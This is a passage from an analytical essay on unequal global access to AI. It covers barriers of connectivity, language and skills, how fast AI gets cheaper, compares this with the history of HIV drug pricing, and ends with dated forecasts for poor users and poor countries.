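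The essay's more important objection is that Claude is only part of the market, so a country whose people prefer ChatGPT may look like a low user. Microsoft's estimates cover many AI products, and *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) gives a correlation of 0.83 between countries' rankings by income and by AI use. Some of that correlation comes from the method, because Microsoft multiplies AI use by computer ownership, which also rises with income. Still, richer countries use AI more in two independent sets of data, though neither can show whether this will make them grow faster.

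### Electricity, connections and devices

Health researchers often count how many patients remain at each step from diagnosis to successful treatment. Microsoft's figures for early 2026 allow a similar count for AI. The last column below is the North's success rate at each step divided by the South's, counting only people who passed the step before.

| Step | Global North | Global South | North's advantage at this step |
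|---|---|---|---|
| Has electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 |
| Uses the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.24 |
| Has basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.06 |
| Uses generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.23 |

Multiplying the four advantages gives the overall ratio of 1.79. The step of getting online explains about as much of the difference as the final step, where people have everything on the list and still do not use AI. This breakdown is rough because the figures cover different years and age groups.

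Misra and colleagues think internet access is the main barrier. In the 15 countries with the fewest people online, an average of 23 per cent of internet users use AI, compared with 20 per cent in other countries. In Zambia, 12 per cent of working-age people use AI, but 34 per cent of those online do.

The first people to get online in a poor country tend to be richer and better educated than those still offline, so newcomers may use AI less. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that newcomers may have weaker digital skills. Even if newcomers used AI as much as existing internet users do, raising internet use in the South to the North's 90 per cent would lift the South's AI use from 15.4 to about 21 per cent, closing a little under half of the gap with the North.

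People who are offline more often need a phone than network coverage. The mobile industry association GSMA estimated in 2025 that about 300 million people lived outside mobile internet coverage, while 3.1 billion had coverage but did not use it. For the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries, the cheapest internet-enabled phone costs about half a month's income, so using even a free chatbot is expensive if they have to buy a phone first.

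### Language

People use AI less in countries where most of the population speaks a language with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, even after accounting for income and internet access, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Other differences between countries could still explain the gap, but changes over time also suggest that language matters.

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered about 70 per cent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test in English but only 50 per cent in Japanese. By 2024, GPT-4o had narrowed that gap from 20 points to nine. On a harder test in 2025, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. The share of people using AI in Japan rose by a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026.

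AI use in South Korea surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. It reached 40.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). But other things changed at the same time, including government policy in Japan. South Korea and Japan also both had fast internet and an educated population waiting for a better product. A model fluent in Chichewa would not spread as fast in Malawi, because many people there are still offline.

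Developers are less likely to notice poor performance in smaller languages. The test Microsoft uses to track progress covers 14 languages besides English, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Chichewa, Lao or Khmer.

Language can raise the price as well. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Developers charge by the token, so some users paid many times more to ask the same question, or ran out of free use sooner.

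### Skills and the kind of work people do

Otis and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya a free GPT-4 assistant that offered advice through WhatsApp, so language, phones and price were not the main obstacles. On average, the assistant made no clear difference to business performance. Owners who were doing well at the start improved by about 15 per cent, while those who were struggling did about 8 per cent worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but the stronger owners were better at choosing which advice to follow.

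People may also improve with practice. Anthropic found in March 2026 that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was three points among people doing the same kind of task. If practice is the reason, people who start late will be at a disadvantage even once they have the same model. But people who found Claude unhelpful may have stopped using it, and Claude judged which conversations had succeeded.

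Skills also affect who gains within a country. The International Monetary Fund's *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (2026) found that about one in ten job advertisements in advanced economies asked for at least one new skill, compared with one in twenty in emerging economies. Many of these skills were in information technology. In Britain and the United States, advertised pay was about 3 per cent higher for jobs that asked for a new skill. The skill may not have caused the higher pay, since employers may ask for new skills mainly in jobs that already paid better.

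Many people have little use for AI in their current jobs. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of conversations in Claude's consumer app in February 2026. Across American states, where nearly everyone can get online, the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs accounted for almost two-thirds of the variation in Claude use, and income mattered less. A country where most people farm or sell goods in markets will probably use a product like Claude less, however cheap it is.

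People in the poorest countries do use Claude, but for a different mix of tasks. Work is the most common use overall, but Anthropic found that schoolwork made up a larger share of use in the poorest countries than elsewhere, and personal matters made up a larger share in rich countries.

### Small AI or the most capable systems?

The World Bank thinks developing countries can gain most from what it calls small AI, meaning affordable tools that do a particular task and suit local languages and needs. Its *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends these tools over building frontier models because weak electricity, connections, data and skills limit what countries can do with AI. The phone model for cassava disease, for example, works without a signal or a subscription, and a farmer needs fewer skills to take a photograph than to write a good question.

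The case for bringing the most capable systems to poor countries is that these countries have the fewest experts. A doctor in Boston who gets a bad answer from AI can ask a colleague, but a nurse in a remote clinic may have nobody to ask. She also sees patients with many kinds of illness, and a tool built for one disease will not help with the others. Each narrow tool needs its own data, testing and maintenance, whereas one general model can handle thousands of tasks.

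The World Bank mainly argues against *building* frontier models, which few developing countries could afford anyway. A country can use someone else's frontier model for difficult questions and small tools for routine ones. Small tools work better where the task is narrow and the connection is poor, but they cannot replace a frontier model in scientific research.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. Software based on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, but the study found no clear difference in how many patients felt better afterwards. OpenAI helped run the study, so it had an interest in the result.

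At first, clinicians with the tool left its most serious warnings unresolved in more than a third of visits. Penda then sent respected colleagues to coach them, tracked how they used the tool and praised those who used it well. The share fell to about a fifth, with the same model and at no charge to the clinicians.

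## What does the medical record predict for access to frontier AI?

Today's AI capabilities will probably become cheap much faster than HIV drugs did, and most people who are online should be able to use them within a few years. The medical record is less reassuring for people who need the newest model or are still offline, and for patients waiting for drugs that AI helped discover.

### How fast does AI get cheaper?

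The cost of getting a given test score from AI has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). At that rate, a 100-fold fall takes about 22 months (ln(100) / ln(13) = 1.8 years). The price of HIV treatment took over two decades to fall more than 200-fold, while the cost of AI would fall 200-fold in about 25 months.

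The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. Epoch AI worked out the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates over three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

In that example, the cost fell more than 80-fold a year, far above the average. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and two years later they fall by 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. A drug patent lets a company charge extra for years.

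Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching a fixed score with any model, so its results don't show that the newest model gets cheaper. Likewise, the price of generic statins doesn't predict what the next heart drug will cost at launch. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found, in data from April 2024 to November 2025, that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the leading models through the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The leading models were getting bigger and doing more reasoning for each answer.

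Prices have fallen much more slowly on broader measures. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a quality-adjusted index of 21,024 list prices and estimates that prices per token fell about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 59 per cent. It could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, though its task data were too thin to test Epoch AI's figure. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses prices and sales on OpenRouter and estimates a quality-adjusted fall of about 70 per cent a year.

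| Study | What the researchers tracked | Fall per year | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed test score | 13-fold | 22 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a fixed test score, 2024–25 | 5- to 10-fold | 24 to 34 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quality-adjusted price on OpenRouter | 70% | 3.8 years |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted list prices | 40% | 9 years |

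By Zhu's measure, AI prices are falling more slowly than HIV drug prices did between 1996 and 2001, when they fell by an average of about half each year. But Zhu's index covers all models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. A clinic in Kenya that needs one task done can switch whenever a cheaper model can do it, so Epoch AI's figure is closer to the price fall the clinic could get. The clinic still shouldn't count on a 13-fold fall every year, because seeing a patient is much more complicated than answering an exam question.

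### Always three generations behind

Suppose a user has to wait 12 months before each new model becomes affordable, and a new generation comes out every four months. The user eventually gets every model, but always after three newer generations have come out.

The length of the wait depends on the user's budget. If a user can pay only 1/*k* of what a task costs when a model first manages it, and that cost falls 13-fold a year, then

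wait in years = ln(k) / ln(13)

A user who can pay a thirteenth of the launch cost waits 12 months, while one who can pay a hundredth waits 22 months and is more than five generations behind.

The wait also gets longer if each new model costs more to run than the last. In the most favourable of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the cost of reaching a given score falls 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the leading models rises 3-fold. Even at those rates, each year's best model takes about six months longer than the previous year's to come within the same budget (log 3 / log 10 = 0.48 years). This is an inference from their two trends, which they did not combine in this way, and their data end in November 2025. Some leading models, including Fable 5.2, have since become cheaper per token, so the wait may no longer be growing.

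### When does being behind matter?

A pill works whatever the neighbour takes. So does sound medical advice from an older model. In other uses, the value of a model depends on what rivals have. A simple way to write this is

benefit = a × (own model's ability) + b × (own model's ability − rival's model's ability)

where *a* measures the absolute value of a better model and *b* the value of being ahead of a rival. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its capability index since September 2024. If that continues, a user who is always a year behind also gains 14 points a year but stays 14 points below the frontier. For a nurse, *b* is close to zero, so her benefit keeps growing. A trader in financial markets may have a large *b* and a small *a*, because the profit goes to whoever spots a mispriced share first. The trader keeps losing to better-equipped rivals,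 however good the older model becomes.

Cyber defence is similar, because attackers can be anywhere and will use the best model they can get. Hospital software that was safe from last year's attackers might be easy for this year's attackers to break into.

In litigation, only some of AI's benefits depend on having a better model than the other side. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, points out that American landlords hire lawyers for eviction cases and tenants usually don't. He also cites a Stanford study in which law professors preferred AI's answers to difficult legal questions over those of other professors 75 per cent of the time. A tenant without a lawyer could gain a lot from an old model that spots a faulty eviction notice. But if the case depends on which side can search more documents or find the better argument, the landlord's newer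 model gives the landlord an advantage.

Customers' choices give some idea of where an older model is good enough. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of spending on OpenRouter halved within 12 weeks of its launch period. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. A leading model's share of use halved in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play, but it did not fall at all in translation.

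Programmers may switch to a new model because it finishes jobs the old one couldn't, rather than because their competitors have switched, and OpenRouter's customers can change models very easily. But if translators who could switch so easily stay with an older model, a user in a poor country probably loses little by translating with one too.

### Drugs that AI helps to discover

There is little evidence yet on access plans for drugs that AI helped to discover, partly because few have come close to being sold. One of the most advanced by mid-2025 was rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed with generative AI to treat a fatal lung disease. It had completed a mid-stage trial with 71 patients in China. In August 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published two AI-designed antibiotics that worked in mice, and a non-profit, Phare Bio, took on developing them further.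 A non-profit has less reason to charge high prices but still has to find money for trials. Gilead signed its lenacapavir licences only eight months before the drug's American approval for HIV prevention, so it would be early for drugs at these stages to have such licences.

AI could bring drugs to poor countries sooner without narrowing the gap with rich ones. If AI shortened the search for a drug by three years, but low-income countries still waited eight years after the first launch, everyone would get the drug three years earlier and the gap would stay the same. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of research will advance less by 2030 than the digital ones. Trials, factories and the clinics where many patients in poor countries miss out on treatment are all physical.

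Cheaper research would not automatically make drugs cheaper either. A company with a patent charges what buyers will pay, regardless of what the research cost. The price would fall if AI helped several companies find rival drugs for the same disease, since buyers could then choose between them.

Cheaper research could do the most for diseases that companies now ignore. If ten million poor patients could each pay $30 more than a drug costs to make, that would bring in $300 million, enough to justify $200 million of research but not $1 billion. Companies have developed so few drugs for tropical diseases that even a modest increase would be a large improvement. AI would have to make trials much cheaper too, because they account for a large part of the cost of developing a drug.

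### Will the market spread AI without help?

In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) uses Epoch AI's figures to argue that models are getting smarter and cheaper at once. Other evidence also supports the view that markets will spread AI without help. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI's effective price had fallen 38 per cent since 1 August and Anthropic's 22 per cent. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip were at most a year behind the frontier. The capacity to run AI agents also rose 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

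Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close the gap in access. Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, fears a "tokenocracy", in which justice and opportunity go to those with the largest AI budgets.

The best evidence for a lasting divide is how much AI heavy users consume. Asia Times (2026) reports that American businesses' spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and early 2026. It also reports that 85,000 people at one firm may have used as much as 4 per cent of the world's tokens. That would be almost 4,000 times the average per person. At another firm, one employee used 281 billion tokens in a month, which would cost about $560,000 at GPT-6.1 Sol's list price for input tokens. If companies keep finding uses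 for this many tokens, they can absorb new capacity as fast as anyone builds it.

Even fairly well-off people can run short of AI use. The British journalist James O'Malley pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and sometimes goes days with no allowance left, but he cannot easily afford the $100 plan, which offers five times as much. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) expects people with more money to get more done with AI agents and so pull further ahead.

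Frazier cites electricity as a precedent. In 1930 nearly 90 per cent of American urban homes had it but only about 10 per cent of farms did, and federal loans helped to close the gap, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026). Power companies had little reason to run a long line to a single farm, however cheap electricity became. The parallel is good for a village without internet access but weaker for a poor American with a phone, who can already open a free chatbot.

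Mobile phones are a better precedent for people who are online but short of money. Caribou compares access to AI with airtime, which many people bought in small prepaid amounts because they could not afford a monthly contract. Prepaid plans let them make calls, but they had fewer minutes than richer customers.

Much of the disagreement arises because the writers are discussing different products. Tabarrok's evidence concerns the price of a fixed ability, and it is strong enough that we can expect basic help from AI to reach most people who are online. Wheeler and Frazier are more likely to be right about agents, where richer users can always buy more.

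Both sides could still be wrong about long-run prices. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans compares forecasting them to forecasting the broadband market in 1998, because nobody knows future supply or demand.

### How AI could widen the gap between countries

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti et al., 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper, uses a model of the world economy to estimate how unequal access to AI could affect national incomes. The model accounts for how much of a country's work AI can affect, how well prepared the country is to use AI, and its access to data and technology. In the model, AI widens the income gap between countries, and the boost to growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income ones. Better preparation and access reduce the difference but are unlikely to remove it.

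A much simpler calculation shows why:

gain in output = share of work AI can help with × share of that work where people use it × saving when they do

Suppose AI can help with 40 per cent of the work in a rich country, people use it for half of that work, and it saves 25 per cent of the cost where they use it. The overall gain is 5 per cent. In a poor country where many people farm, AI might help with 20 per cent of the work and people might use it for a tenth of that, for a gain of 0.5 per cent at the same rate of saving. If people there also used it for half of the work it can help with, their gain would be 2.5 per cent, so equal access would cut the difference between the countries from tenfold to twofold.

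The gains may also go to few people within a poor country. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used Claude conversations to see which occupations AI was helping. Their index is zero when the benefits are spread evenly and close to one when nearly all go to the best-paid occupations. It was 0.49 in the United States and 0.98 in Tanzania, where professionals make up less than 5 per cent of workers.

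The Tanzanian figure may exaggerate the problem. Fan and Nguyen classify each conversation by its task, without knowing the user's job, so a poor student who asks for help with coursework can count as a teacher. The index also fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026. But the pattern matches that in medicine, where new drugs often reach a wealthy minority first.

### Forecasts by group

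The forecasts and probabilities below are inferences from the evidence on medicines and AI, not published estimates. The first four are for the end of 2029.

| Group | Forecast | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor users in rich countries | Free plans answer everyday questions with a model at least as good as the best public one of a year earlier | 80% | Independent tests put free plans more than a year behind |
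| Poor users in rich countries | The poorest fifth use less than half as much agent computing per person as the richest fifth | 85% | Usage data show that they use half as much or more |
| Middle-income countries | Leading American developers discount basic plans in most large markets but charge the American price for API use | 70% | Two or more of them halve API prices for these countries |
| Low-income countries | Fewer than a quarter of working-age people use generative AI | 80% | Microsoft or a similar source estimates a quarter or more |
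| Low-income countries | Of drugs discovered with AI that first launch by 2030, fewer than half go on sale in a typical country within ten years | 85% | Half or more do |

Most poor people in rich countries already have a phone and an internet connection, and companies want them as future customers. Answering their short questions also costs very little, unlike running agents for them. Statins helped wealthy Americans about twice as much as poor ones, and the gap in benefits from agents could easily be larger. If the second forecast fails, the most likely reason is a public token allowance like the one Frazier proposes.

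Middle-income countries are often too rich to qualify for donors' help, though most of their people can't afford full price. AI developers are competing for users in large middle-income countries such as India and Indonesia, an advantage these countries lacked with many new drugs, and this should keep basic plans cheap. An API discount is less likely because resellers could sell the discounted access to customers in rich countries. This forecast is the least certain of the five, since better identity checks or a strong open-weight rival could change what developers are willing to offer. A new American restriction could also end the discounts.

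In low-income countries only about a quarter of people are online, so even a free model in every local language would leave most people out. AI use there would reach a quarter of working-age people by the end of 2029 only if internet access spread quickly or nearly everyone online used AI. Cheap phones and AI services that work by voice call could make this forecast wrong.

The drug forecast rests on the longest record. Within ten years, low-income countries got fewer than half of even the most promising new drugs. Using AI to find a molecule doesn't give a company a new reason to sell it in Malawi. Licences and donors' money brought lenacapavir to low-income countries much sooner, but few drugs get that much help. The forecast can't be fully judged until about 2040, but the first arrivals should give an early sign. In the past, low-income countries waited nine years for a quarter of new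 drugs to arrive. If a quarter of AI-discovered drugs arrive within four years, the forecast is probably too pessimistic.
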